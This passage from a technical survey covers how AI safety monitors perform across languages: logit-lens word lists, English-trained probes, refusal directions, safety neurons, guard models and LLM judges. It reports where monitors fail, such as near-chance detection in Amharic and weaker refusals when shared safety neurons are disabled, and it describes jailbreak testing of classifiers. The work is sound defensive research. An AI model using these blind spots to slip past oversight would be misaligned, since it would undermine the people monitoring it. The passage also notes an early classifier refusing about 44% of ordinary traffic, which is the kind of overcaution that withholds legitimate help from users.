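Sums of raw probabilities have a weakness too. Suppose the model becomes almost certain that a comma comes next, and the comma takes 0.90 of the probability. Everything else in the example shrinks to a tenth of its former value, so the sum for the concept falls from 0.18 to 0.018 and the alarm stops. The token 假 has only moved from first place to second. Comparing the concept with control words avoids this problem:

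score = log (summed probability of concept tokens) − log (summed probability of control tokens)

The comma shrinks both sums by the same factor, so their difference stays the same. The best score in the study by Donnelly and colleagues is also a difference of this kind, but it uses deployment words instead of neutral controls.

The order of operations matters for a multilingual list. Gurnee and colleagues took the logarithm of each word's probability and then averaged, which is reasonable for two English words whose probabilities tend to rise together, but the probabilities of translations often don't. If 假 has a probability of 0.12 and a Thai word has 0.00001, their natural logarithms are −2.1 and −11.5, and the average is −6.8. Adding the Thai word makes the concept look much weaker. Summing the probabilities before taking the logarithm gives −2.1, so an unlikely translation doesn't lower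 the score.

### The cost of a longer list

Every added token is another chance for a false alarm. If all tokens are equally likely to pass the cutoff by chance, then:

expected false hits = tokens on the list × readings × chance rate

A reading here is one layer at one position, so 30 layers at 50 positions make 1,500 readings. With an illustrative chance rate of 1 in 100,000 per token and reading, the results are:

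| Tokens on the list | Expected false hits in 1,500 readings | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.45 | 36% |
| 300 | 4.5 | 99% |

The last column assumes that false hits are independent. In practice, a token often stays near the top for several layers, so false hits cluster and fewer messages contain any. But 50 positions is a short message, and a conversation of 1,000 tokens would have 30,000 readings, with 9 expected false hits for the short list and 90 for the long one.

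The illustrative rate of 1 in 100,000 is below the average for a token. Exactly five tokens reach the top five in any reading, so with a vocabulary of 150,000, the average token gets there once in 30,000 readings. A top-ten rule doubles this average. Rates vary widely between tokens, however. "Test" will rank high on ordinary programming questions, while a rare Chinese word for fraud may almost never appear on harmless text. A single token that passes in 1 of 1,000 readings adds 1.5 expected false hits to the example, as many as 100 tokens at the illustrative rate. Removing a few common words from the list can therefore offset the false hits added by many translations.

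When a concept is rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false. In Anthropic's test of the two-word score, the other tool had flagged only 198 of about 94,000 positions as showing unspoken evaluation awareness. Suppose a threshold catches 80% of the flagged positions and 25% of the rest, which is plausible for an AUC of 0.853. It would raise about 158 correct alarms and more than 23,000 false ones. A score like this may still be useful for comparing sets of transcripts or choosing which transcripts a second system should examine, but it raises too many false alarms to alert a person each time.

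Requiring more evidence reduces false alarms. Gurnee and colleagues told an automated investigator to look for a family of related words, and to trust an idea more if it appeared across several layers or nearby positions. A monitor can likewise require a concept to appear at two separate positions. Agreement between neighbouring layers is weaker evidence because their activations are so similar.

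### Repairing a list

The methods in these studies can be combined into a procedure for a list that has to work in several languages.

1. **Collect tokens from readouts.** Write pairs of texts that differ only in whether the concept is present, such as a genuine and a forged invoice, in several languages and scripts. Record the top 20 tokens at every middle layer and position. Keep tokens that are clearly more common when the concept is present, then confirm them on a second set of texts, because some of the many thousands of tokens in a vocabulary will pass by luck.
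2. **Group the tokens by concept.** Put "fake", " Fake", 假 and 虚假 together, and keep deception separate from remorse or danger. Have speakers of each language check for other meanings. Use a fragment only when another token from the same group supports it.
3. **Set the threshold again.** Run the new list on harmless text in each language, including requests that sound alarming, and choose the cutoff that gives an acceptable rate of false alarms. Compare the old and new lists at the same rate, since a longer list with an unchanged cutoff will nearly always catch more.
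4. **Test on languages that played no part in the first three steps.** Fix the list and threshold before looking at the results.

Translating an English list is a reasonable way to start the first step, but it can't replace the readouts. In a card-counting task, Molinari and Bettineschi found that 又一次 ("once again") marked a neutral count and "nonsense" marked a high one, neither of which a translator would have suggested. Both may be peculiar to that task, so words found in one kind of scenario need testing in another. The researchers kept a word for the neutral count only if it appeared at least 1.8 times as often there as for either of the other counts. A builder could use a similar ratio to compare texts with and without the concept.

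Removing the listed directions roughly tests how completely a list covers a concept. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles, which lowered its dishonesty score on one test from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 ethics-related token directions raised the score to 0.22, so the list accounted for most of the improvement. On a second test, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing 63 directions raised it only to 0.23. The researchers suggest that part of the effect came from content outside their list. Running the same check in Russian or Thai could reveal a gap that doesn't appear in English, if the concept measurably changes the model's behaviour.

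If a builder collects tokens in English, Chinese, Russian and Arabic and the monitor then fails on Swahili, the builder can usually find the likely reason in the unfiltered Swahili readouts. If they contain recognisable words for the concept that the list lacks, the builder can add them, but then needs another language for the final test. If the listed tokens appear just below the cutoff, a separate cutoff for Swahili may be enough. If the readouts contain nothing related to the concept, adding words will only cause more false alarms, and the builder has to find out whether the model fails to represent the concept in Swahili or the lens fails to show it.

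## Testing probes trained on English in other languages

A probe needs no word list, but its training examples are usually in English. Before using such a probe on Swahili messages, a developer has to test how well it works in that language.

### Measuring ranking and detection separately

The basic test trains a probe once and changes nothing afterwards:

1. Collect harmful and harmless texts in English, and translate both kinds into every language of interest.
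2. Divide the texts into training and test sets, keeping all translations of a text in the same set. Otherwise the probe may do well on a Thai text only because it has already seen the English version.
3. Record the model's activation h at one layer, usually at the last token of the prompt.
4. Fit a logistic probe to the English training activations.
5. Choose a threshold on further English texts, such as the score that only 1% of harmless texts exceed.
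6. Apply the probe and the threshold unchanged to the other languages.

The probe computes a score and converts it into a probability:

score = w · h + b

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Each language then needs two results. The AUC measures how well the probe ranks harmful texts above harmless ones. The shares of harmful and harmless texts above the fixed threshold show what the monitor would actually do. In this invented example, the threshold is a score of 1.0:

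| | English | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of harmful texts | 3.1, 2.6, 2.2, 1.8, 1.4 | 1.1, 0.6, 0.2, −0.2, −0.6 | 1.3, 0.2, −0.5, −1.4, −2.3 |
| Scores of harmless texts | 0.4, −0.2, −0.7, −1.1, −1.9 | −1.6, −2.2, −2.7, −3.1, −3.9 | 0.7, −0.3, −0.9, −1.6, −2.6 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Harmful texts detected | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

In language A, every score is 2 points lower than in English. Every harmful text still scores above every harmless one, but the monitor misses four of the five harmful texts. Lowering the threshold to −1.0 catches all five without a false alarm. In language B, the monitor also catches only one harmful text, but changing the threshold helps little. Catching all five would require a threshold below −2.3, which would also flag four of the five harmless texts.

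Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, found a pattern close to language A. Using 3,000 mathematics problems in ten languages, they trained probes to predict whether a model will solve a problem before it starts to write. In Qwen3-4B, a probe trained on English had an average AUC of 0.729 in the other nine languages, not far below the 0.758 of probes trained in each language. Its probabilities were much less reliable, differing from the actual success rates by 12.5 percentage points on average, compared with 3.1 for the same-language probes. Part of this error comes from the model's uneven accuracy across languages. Qwen3-4B solved 72% of the problems in English and 15% in Swahili, so a probe trained on English will tend to overestimate its success in Swahili.

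Even within English, a probe threshold tuned on one style of writing may not work on another. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports this for medical text, even where the AUC carried over.

### A refusal direction common to many languages

Some of the best evidence for transfer comes from refusals. Researchers estimate a model's refusal direction by subtraction:

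refusal direction = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, calculated a refusal direction for each of several languages, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts per language. They tested the directions on 572 other harmful prompts in each of 14 languages. When they removed the English direction from the activations, refusals largely disappeared in the other languages too. When they added it, Gemma-2-9B stopped complying with harmful prompts in most languages. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai had similar effects, and the directions were approximately parallel. These interventions show that the direction affects the model's behaviour, which a high AUC alone could not show.

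A probe can work less well in some languages even when the directions are parallel, because harmful and harmless prompts may lie closer together in those languages. Wang and colleagues measured this separation with the silhouette score, which is near 1 for compact, well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.50 for English and 0.22 to 0.32 for German, Thai, Chinese and Yoruba. The gap was much smaller in Gemma, which scored 0.31 for English and 0.23 to 0.29 for the others.

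Most of the 14 languages have plenty of training data, but Yoruba has little, and the models seldom refused in it. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5-14B. The English and Belarusian directions affected refusals in nearly every language tested, although the Belarusian one had little effect in Bashkir. The Bashkir and Tajik directions had no reliable effect, even in their own languages.

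The method may partly explain this, because Wang and colleagues' procedure, which Ivanova reused, discards harmful prompts that the model is unlikely to refuse. Without any intervention, Qwen complied with 88% of harmful prompts in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik, so few usable examples may have remained. The English direction carried over to some extent, and adding it reduced compliance to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. A builder with few examples in a low-resource language may therefore do better with a direction from English than with one estimated in that language.

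A refusal direction is also an imperfect fit for most monitors. Wang and colleagues note that models represent harmfulness and refusal differently and can recognise a harmful request without refusing it. To catch such requests, a builder should label the training texts by what they ask for, not by how the model responded.

### Safety neurons and pathways

Some studies from 2026 looked for smaller components that serve several languages. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, compared activity on 802 harmful and 1,000 ordinary prompts to find neurons associated with refusal in English and six other languages. They kept only the neurons that each language shares with English. Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, extended the search to connections between neurons in neighbouring layers, in English and nine other languages.

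In *Safety Kernel*, Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026) ranked neurons separately in English, Chinese, Italian, Korean, Thai and Bengali, rather than using English as the reference. They took the top 5,000 in each language and kept only the neurons on all six lists. These made up 0.12% of the neurons they analysed in Qwen3-8B and 0.15% in Llama-3.1-8B. For Qwen this is roughly a thousand neurons, whereas six unrelated lists of 5,000 would almost certainly have none in common.

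All three studies disabled the shared components and, for comparison, an equal number of random ones. The table shows the average share of harmful requests that the models then answered on MultiJail, a multilingual safety test:

| Study | Model | Unchanged | Random components disabled | Shared components disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 22% | 23% | 34% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 36% | 41% |
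| Miao and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 44% | 44% | 79% |
| Miao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 41% | 54% |
| Xie and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 16% | 18% | 69% |
| Xie and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 27% | 24% | 72% |

The studies averaged over different languages, so results can only be compared within a row. In every row the shared components matter more than random ones, but the effect in Zhang and colleagues' study is modest. Disabling all of each language's safety neurons raised the rate by 33 points in Qwen and 36 in Llama, while disabling only the shared ones raised it by 12 and 6. This fits poorly with their conclusion that refusal outside English depends mainly on the part shared with English.

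The three teams also searched different parts of the network, so they did not all find the same neurons. The random neurons in the *Safety Kernel* experiment matched the shared ones in number and location. A stricter control would also match the two groups' activity levels, because the ranking favours neurons with large changes in activity, and disabling any very active neurons might disrupt a model.

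These results show that models use some of the same safety mechanisms across languages, which a probe could in principle read. But a probe trained on English may instead rely on activation entries that reflect English wording, since nothing in its training penalises this. The three teams used their findings to retrain models, so it is still unclear whether a probe restricted to the shared neurons would transfer better.

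### Literal and culturally adapted prompts in four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, came to a much more negative conclusion. They translated harmful English questions into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and native speakers corrected the translations. The speakers then wrote a second version of each question, adapted to local usage and culture. For each language, the researchers subtracted the average activation on safe texts from the average on harmful ones, and measured how much of the English difference this reproduced:

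retained share = (d_English · d_language) / (d_English · d_English)

Here d is the harmful average minus the safe average. A share of 100% means that the two kinds of text are as far apart along the English direction as they are in English. A negative share means that harmful texts score lower than safe ones on average. The table gives the results at layer 16, with the literal version first and the adapted version second:

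| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 27.3% / 27.7% | −7.4% / −7.7% | −1.1% / −2.3% |
| Twi | 5.8% / 4.9% | 3.7% / 2.4% | 8.6% / 6.6% |
| Hausa | −1.6% / −3.7% | −0.6% / −2.9% | 1.0% / −2.2% |
| Amharic | −7.4% / −7.6% | 2.1% / 1.9% | −1.2% / 0.5% |

The adapted version has the lower share in 10 of the 12 cases, but never by more than about 3 percentage points. Changing the language has a far larger effect than adapting the text. But some of the adaptations were slight, and one Swahili pair differs only in the word for "fake" ("bandia" in the literal version, "feki" in the adapted one). More thorough rewriting might have had a larger effect.

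The choice of safe texts is a more serious problem. The English ones came from a collection of safety prompts, the Twi ones from a set of parallel translations, and those for the other three languages from collections of instructions. The difference d therefore reflects differences in style and subject between the safe texts and the harmful questions, as well as the difference in harmfulness. If the differences in style and subject vary by language, the retained share can be low even when the model represents harmfulness in the same way across languages. The literal and adapted versions share one set of safe texts, which helps explain why their directions were so similar (cosine similarity of at least 0.95).

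Oppong and colleagues add that the tokenizers in their study split Amharic into many fragments, which may distort its activations. They also applied an English-trained probe to the harmful prompts, and it often gave those in Hausa and Twi a low probability of being unsafe. Without scores for harmless prompts in the same language, we can't tell whether the probe failed to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones or gave lower scores to all prompts in that language.

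### Persona directions in 31 languages

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, compared Qwen3-32B's average activations when it answers as its usual assistant self with those when it plays a character. The difference between the two averages, called the assistant axis, can be used to detect when a model is slipping out of its usual role. They estimated the axis separately in 31 languages, using translations of 30 roles and 50 questions.

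Cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. It averaged 0.846 for high-resource languages, 0.777 for medium-resource ones and 0.577 for low-resource ones. Chinese was an exception, at 0.621, despite its large share of web text. The amount of training data a language usually has is therefore an imperfect guide to whether probes trained on English will work poorly in it.

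Sampling noise explains little of the difference for Swahili. Two separate English runs had a similarity of 0.969, and two Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886. If both languages had the same true axis, this much noise would lower the similarity between their measured axes only to about √(0.969 × 0.886) = 0.93.

A low cosine similarity does not necessarily ruin a probe. Suppose two groups of texts are 4 standard deviations apart in every language, with normally distributed scores. A probe that uses the English direction sees only part of that distance in another language:

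distance seen = 4 × cosine similarity

| Cosine similarity | Distance seen | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 4.0 | 0.998 |
| 0.74 | 3.0 | 0.98 |
| 0.38 | 1.5 | 0.86 |

The ranking is still useful at 0.38, the value for Swahili. Real results would probably be worse, because the groups also lie closer together in low-resource languages. In steering experiments, Yoo and colleagues likewise found only small differences between using a language's own axis and the English one.

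Earlier work used English activations to set a threshold below which the model counts as having drifted from its role. In all 30 other languages, the ordinary assistant's average activation fell below this threshold, so a monitor using it would raise false alarms on normal answers. In the invented example, the same kind of shift made the monitor miss harmful texts instead.

### Where the results conflict

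Some of these disagreements disappear when we compare the languages and concepts each study tested. The directions that Wang and colleagues found to be parallel came mostly from well-resourced languages. Yoo and colleagues also found high similarity for such languages, though for a different concept. Ivanova's weak results come from languages that the earlier study did not include.

The conflict over Swahili and Amharic is harder to explain. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, found that harmfulness remains easy to detect in both. They derived one direction from ten high-resource languages pooled together, then tested it on 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in each of 23 languages. In most languages the AUC was above 0.85, and even the weakest low-resource results were far above chance. Scores on harmful prompts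 shifted downwards in the low-resource languages, as in language A. One of their three models was Qwen2.5-7B, which they read at layer 15. Oppong and colleagues read the same model at layer 16, so neither the model, the languages nor the layer can account for such different conclusions. The most likely cause is the choice of harmless texts, which in Aziz and colleagues' study were translations of the same English prompts in every language.

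Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, show how much the harmless texts matter. They trained one English probe on harmful prompts and everyday instructions, and another on XSTest, a collection in which harmless prompts use much the same wording as harmful ones. Each set had 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, which they translated into nine languages. The table shows the AUC for some of them:

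| Language | Everyday instructions, Qwen2.5-7B | Similar wording, Qwen2.5-7B | Similar wording, Aya-Expanse-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.974 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 |

The probe seems to work in every language tested when the prompts are everyday instructions, but some of that success may come from superficial cues. Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.688 on these texts, but only 0.534 on XSTest. When safe and unsafe prompts have similar wording, the probe ranks Amharic prompts barely better than chance, so no threshold would make the monitor work in that language.

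Translation quality does not fully explain the drop in AUC. It fell by 0.208 for Telugu, 0.039 for Arabic and 0.019 for Vietnamese, although the translations scored about equally well on an automatic measure of quality. Splitting words into many tokens may contribute, but Hindi's AUC fell by only 0.069 even though Hindi needs about as many tokens per English word in Qwen as Amharic does (5.3 and 5.2).

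The experiment has two weaknesses. The harmful prompts changed along with the harmless ones, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the harmless texts. Balani and Panda also trained on all the English prompts and tested on translations of those same prompts. This overlap probably helps the probe most in languages where a translation produces nearly the same activation as the original, so it could exaggerate the gap between French and Telugu. The safest reading is still that English probes can often separate obvious cases in low-resource languages, but may fail on the borderline messages that make up many of a monitor's difficult cases.

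### Choosing layers and training languages

If translations of a sentence have similar activations at some layer, a probe trained there has a better chance of transferring. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, turned this idea into a selection rule. For each layer they calculated:

U-Score = average similarity of translations − average similarity of unrelated sentences in the two languages

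In Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, the score for natural languages was highest at layer 57. A small neural network trained on activations from that layer, averaged over all tokens of a prompt, had an average accuracy of 73.4% on four sets of toxic and harmless texts. The average was 64.4% at layer 10, 68.3% at layer 75 and 59.1% at the last layer. These results support using a layer where the score is high, but they don't show that layer 57 is the best one, because it was compared with only three others.

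A layer can represent translations similarly without representing harmfulness well, so the U-Score should only be used to narrow the choice of layer. Performance on English is a poor guide if the test is too easy. In Aya, the best layer for separating harmful English prompts from everyday instructions was layer 3 of 32, where the probe was probably relying on surface features. When the harmless prompts were worded like the harmful ones, the best layer was 20. Paganelli and colleagues chose one layer per model by how well it predicted in all nine non-English languages, using problems they had kept out of both training and testing. A builder can choose a layer the same way, using harmful texts and harmless ones that resemble them.

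Training on several languages makes it harder for a probe to rely on features of English. Paganelli and colleagues tested this by replacing 2,100 English training problems with the same number split evenly across ten languages. In Qwen3-4B, the average AUC outside English rose from 0.729 to 0.741, and the average error of the probe's probabilities fell from 12.5 to 4.3 percentage points. Both measures improved in all eight model configurations.

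The benefit can extend to languages missing from the training data. Verma and colleagues translated 2,800 English examples into 52 natural languages and 20 artificial codes, and trained on half of the resulting 73 languages. Accuracy averaged 81.9% on the unseen half. This figure is inflated because most of the benchmarks seem to contain only harmful prompts, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100% on them. On the two benchmarks that also contain harmless texts, accuracy in unseen languages was 72.8% and 71.4%.

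Aziz and colleagues added examples from a single low-resource language to their high-resource training data, then tested on both that language and others. In Gemma, the F1 score was almost the same whether the test language matched the added one (0.912) or not (0.908). In Llama, it was 0.804 with a match and 0.628 without. A builder therefore cannot assume that adding one African or Asian language to the training data will be enough to cover the rest.

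### Correcting for the language

If an activation is roughly the sum of a part for the concept and a part for the language, a builder can try to remove the language part. The simplest way is to subtract the average activation of ordinary texts in the same language:

new score = w · (h − m) + b = (w · h + b) − w · m

Here m is that average, and the builder also centres the English training data before fitting the probe. For a given language, w · m is a single number, so the correction shifts every score by the same amount. For a linear probe, this is equivalent to setting a separate threshold for that language. The correction would fix language A in the invented example but would not help language B.

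The correction needs only ordinary text, with no labelled harmful examples, but the texts in the two languages must be comparable. If m is computed from news articles in Hausa and chat messages in English, the correction will include the difference between news and chat. Removing whole directions that distinguish languages is more drastic and can change the ranking, for better or worse, because those directions may also contain some of the concept.

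The evidence that such corrections help a monitor is indirect. Oppong and colleagues found that Swahili prompts in Llama had negative raw scores along the English direction, even though the difference between harmful and safe Swahili texts pointed in a similar direction to the English one (cosine similarity of 0.46). A shift in scores across a whole language can therefore hide the difference between its harmful and safe texts.

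A builder with labelled examples in the target language can set the threshold directly. Aziz and colleagues kept their high-resource direction and chose a new threshold for each low-resource language. One or two harmful and harmless examples often improved the F1 score, and with so few examples, changing the threshold usually worked better than estimating a new direction in the target language. How much target-language examples help depends on the model. When Aziz and colleagues used a related classifier to decide when to strengthen a model's refusals, the gap between refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in Llama fell from 26.6 to 19.0 percentage points without target-language examples. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples, it rose to 41.5. In Qwen, the same examples raised the gap only from 38.6 to 42.4.

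That experiment also shows why refusals are a poor measure of detection. The classifier had correctly flagged 68% of the harmful prompts that Qwen still failed to refuse, so a monitor would have caught those. In Gemma, the classifier had missed 94% of the harmful prompts that the model still failed to refuse.

A single correction for all languages is less effective. Paganelli and colleagues rescaled their English probes' scores using data from all ten languages. When the task was to choose the cheapest model likely to solve a problem, this closed only 26% of the gap in usefulness between the English and multilingual probes. A common rescaling cannot correct shifts that differ between languages, and it cannot improve the ranking.

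A builder can measure the effect of setting a separate threshold for each language by comparing detection rates under global and local thresholds with the same target false-alarm rate. *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (2026) does this for detectors of hidden statistical marks in generated text, with a target of 1%. Local thresholds changed detection by only about 3 percentage points where it was already strong, but restored nearly all of it for one detector that had failed. Detection got worse in some languages, which can happen when the global threshold was too lenient there and caught more text but also raised more false alarms.

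A few examples are enough to notice a large shift, but not to show that the false alarm rate is low. With 32 harmless texts, a single false alarm is a rate of 3%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, a builder needs about 300 harmless texts in that language with no false alarms, including some that sound harmful. The monitor must also identify the language of each message before it can apply the right threshold. For messages that mix languages, the builder must set and test a threshold on mixed text.

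## Checking filters that read prompts, answers and written reasoning

Companies that build on someone else's model usually lack access to its activations, which probes require, so they have to rely on text filters. A filter may be a list of keywords, a classifier trained on labelled examples, or a general language model instructed to judge each message.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, compared several text filters in 11 languages, using hate-speech tests that native speakers had written or checked. They counted false alarms on harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as a sentence that quotes an insult to condemn it. They also counted misses on hateful sentences that contain no slurs or swear words. Each cell gives the false-alarm rate first and the miss rate second, in percent:

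| Language | Keyword list | Toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53 / 61 | 52 / 42 | 26 / 9 | 61 / 1 |
| Mandarin | 42 / 54 | 62 / 19 | 23 / 24 | 61 / 6 |
| French | 21 / 74 | 42 / 54 | 30 / 12 | 63 / 5 |
| Polish | 14 / 85 | 41 / 46 | 31 / 19 | 64 / 3 |
| Arabic | 4 / 100 | 44 / 52 | 29 / 63 | 69 / 16 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0 / 100 | 58 / 19 | 20 / 77 | 57 / 40 |

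The last two columns are for guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. They usually judge requests to a chatbot rather than hate speech, so the differences between languages are more informative than the absolute rates. All three researchers have ties to a company that develops moderation systems based on behaviour instead of vocabulary, although they did not test its product.

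### Keyword lists

The keyword list came from HurtLex, a lexicon of offensive Italian words translated into more than fifty languages. It missed every hateful Hindi sentence because its Hindi words are in the Devanagari script, while the test sentences use Latin letters, as much informal Hindi does online. For the same reason, it raised no false alarms in Hindi, so it would seem to work best in that language if judged by false alarms alone.

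In other languages, the list caught hateful sentences largely by matching words for groups of people, such as "gay" or 黑人 ("Black people"), which are just as common in harmless sentences. Adding words doesn't solve this. When Sabadin and colleagues put very common words back on the English list, misses fell from 61% to 46%, but false alarms rose from 53% to 70%. In Chinese, which has no spaces between words, the filter also matches characters inside longer words, such as the 假 ("fake") in the word for "holiday".

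### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier can catch harmful sentences that contain no listed word, but its scores can shift between languages, as a probe's can. The toxicity classifier typically gave harmless sentences a score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, which is not in its listed training data. Setting a separate threshold for each language, instead of 0.5 for all of them, would remove few errors because the classifier's AUC was between 0.52 and 0.64 in all 11 languages. It missed few harmful Hindi sentences, but it also flagged 58% of the harmless ones.

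The larger guard models were much better at ranking, with an average AUC of 0.81 in nine of the languages for both Qwen3Guard 8B and PolyGuard, compared with 0.65 for Qwen3Guard 0.6B. In Arabic and romanised Hindi, the AUC stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 for all three. Native speakers had little trouble with these sentences, so the sentences themselves were not the problem. PolyGuard's training data includes both Arabic and Hindi, so a language's presence on a model's list of supported languages is weak evidence that the model can classify text in it.

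### Scores of current guard models

Meta's Llama Guard, which first appeared in 2023, supports English and seven other languages, according to *PL-Guard* (2025). *PolyGuard* (2025) extended coverage to 17 languages with 1.91 million training conversations. It also introduced PolyGuardPrompts, a test of about 29,000 items that later models use for comparison. Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, collected scores on this test for many guard models and added their own. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for judging prompts and for judging answers:

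| Guard model | Parameters | Prompts | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 68.0 | 65.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 62.1 | 53.4 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7 billion | 87.1 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 billion | 84.3 | 77.6 |
| HaloGuard 1.0 | 4 billion | 88.0 | – |
| HaloGuard 2.0-Poly | 0.8 billion | – | 83.1 |

The prompt scores for Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard come from a slightly different version of the test. In a separate comparison from November 2026, *PGuard* (2026) reports the highest scores for PolyGuard-Qwen on prompts (86.9) and YuFeng-XGuard-8B on answers (79.3).

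An F1 score doesn't show whether a filter mostly raises false alarms or misses harmful prompts. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that 96% of Llama Guard 3's alarms on these prompts were correct, but that it caught only 58% of the harmful ones. On RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic prompts, it caught 29%. A team that reviewed only the alarms would overestimate the filter because it wouldn't see the prompts the filter missed.

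An average over 17 languages can also hide poor performance in one of them. HaloGuard 2.0-Poly missed 4.6% of harmful answers in English and 22.2% in Hindi, where its F1 score was 64.2. The test has roughly 280 harmful answers per language, so this gap is far too large to be chance. Thai was the next weakest, with an F1 score of 73.9, while Arabic and the European and East Asian languages were within 4.4 points of English.

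The overall score of 83.1 probably overstates how well the model would do on new data. Lenin and colleagues used the model's failures on PolyGuardPrompts as the starting point for extra training examples, and the score rose by 18.2 points after that training. The extra training targeted the kinds of mistakes the model had made on the test, although it did not include the test items themselves.

Filters need not perform much worse in Hindi and other Indian languages than in English. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports an average F1 score of 87.9 on prompts in ten Indian languages, compared with 89.1 in English, though on its own test data. To reduce the training needed to cover 100 languages, *CREST* (2025) sorts them into groups and trains a classifier only on 13 well-resourced languages chosen to represent those groups.

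Most of this training and test data is translated English. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) notes that this is true of both its own multilingual data and PolyGuardPrompts. Translated text contains little local slang, mixed language or informal spelling. This may partly explain why Arabic results are fine on PolyGuardPrompts but poor in the tests with sentences written by native speakers, although those tests also used different guard models and a different task.

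### General language models as judges

A general language model can judge a message by a written policy without training on labelled examples. It relies on what it has learned about the message's language, so a common failure would be to take an idiom literally. For example, Spanish "matar el gusanillo" means to have a snack, but its literal meaning is "to kill the little worm". For the same reason, the model can miss a threat that uses a harmless-sounding local euphemism.

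Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, isolated the effect of language on judges that monitor AI agents. Before each action, the judge reads the user's request and the agent's work so far, then allows or blocks the action. The researchers took 1,220 labelled actions and translated the user's request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. Everything else stayed identical, so a change of verdict had to come from the language or from the judge's own randomness. To measure the randomness, they also tested versions in which only the spacing changed.

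The largest commercial models barely changed. Claude Sonnet 5 had no significant shift in German, French or Turkish, and the researchers did not test it in Swahili or Amharic. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave identical verdicts in every language, but it gave the same verdicts when the researchers withheld the request, so its stability doesn't show how well it understands Amharic.

Smaller models made different errors. When requests were in Amharic rather than English, Nemotron Nano 9B caught 7.4 percentage points fewer attacks, while Nemotron 3.5 30B blocked 5.0 points more harmless actions. Four models trained to guard agents were the least stable. Switching to Amharic changed 6.2% more of their verdicts than changing only the spacing did, compared with 3.0% for five small general models. Some of these changes were improvements, since one guard raised fewer false alarms after translation. But translating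 one instruction into Turkish raised the share of its actions that a guard blocked from 12% to 92%.

Researchers also often use such judges to score other models, and rarely check them in each language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes several studies that give no reliability figures by language, including one that judged Arabic with a method validated only in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports a joint testing exercise across languages. It found a language model useful as a first judge but concluded that subtle harms still need human review.

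### Translated data in Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two Anthropic filters, both language models fine-tuned partly on translated text. One checks prompts and the other checks answers token by token. The team wrote rules for permitted and forbidden content and had a language model generate examples of both. They then varied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

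Outside testers spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours trying to break an early version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and found no jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions. That version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and, on automated tests, cut the share of successful jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

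These numbers don't show how much the translations helped. Sharma and colleagues found that adding more kinds of variation to the training data generally improved detection, but they didn't test translation by itself. Their main automated test used 5,681 jailbreak attempts built from techniques not among the training variations. Since translation was one of those variations, the test probably excluded simple translated requests. The result is good evidence that the filters handle unfamiliar attacks, but it doesn't measure how often they would miss a request in Swahili.

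### Translating into English first

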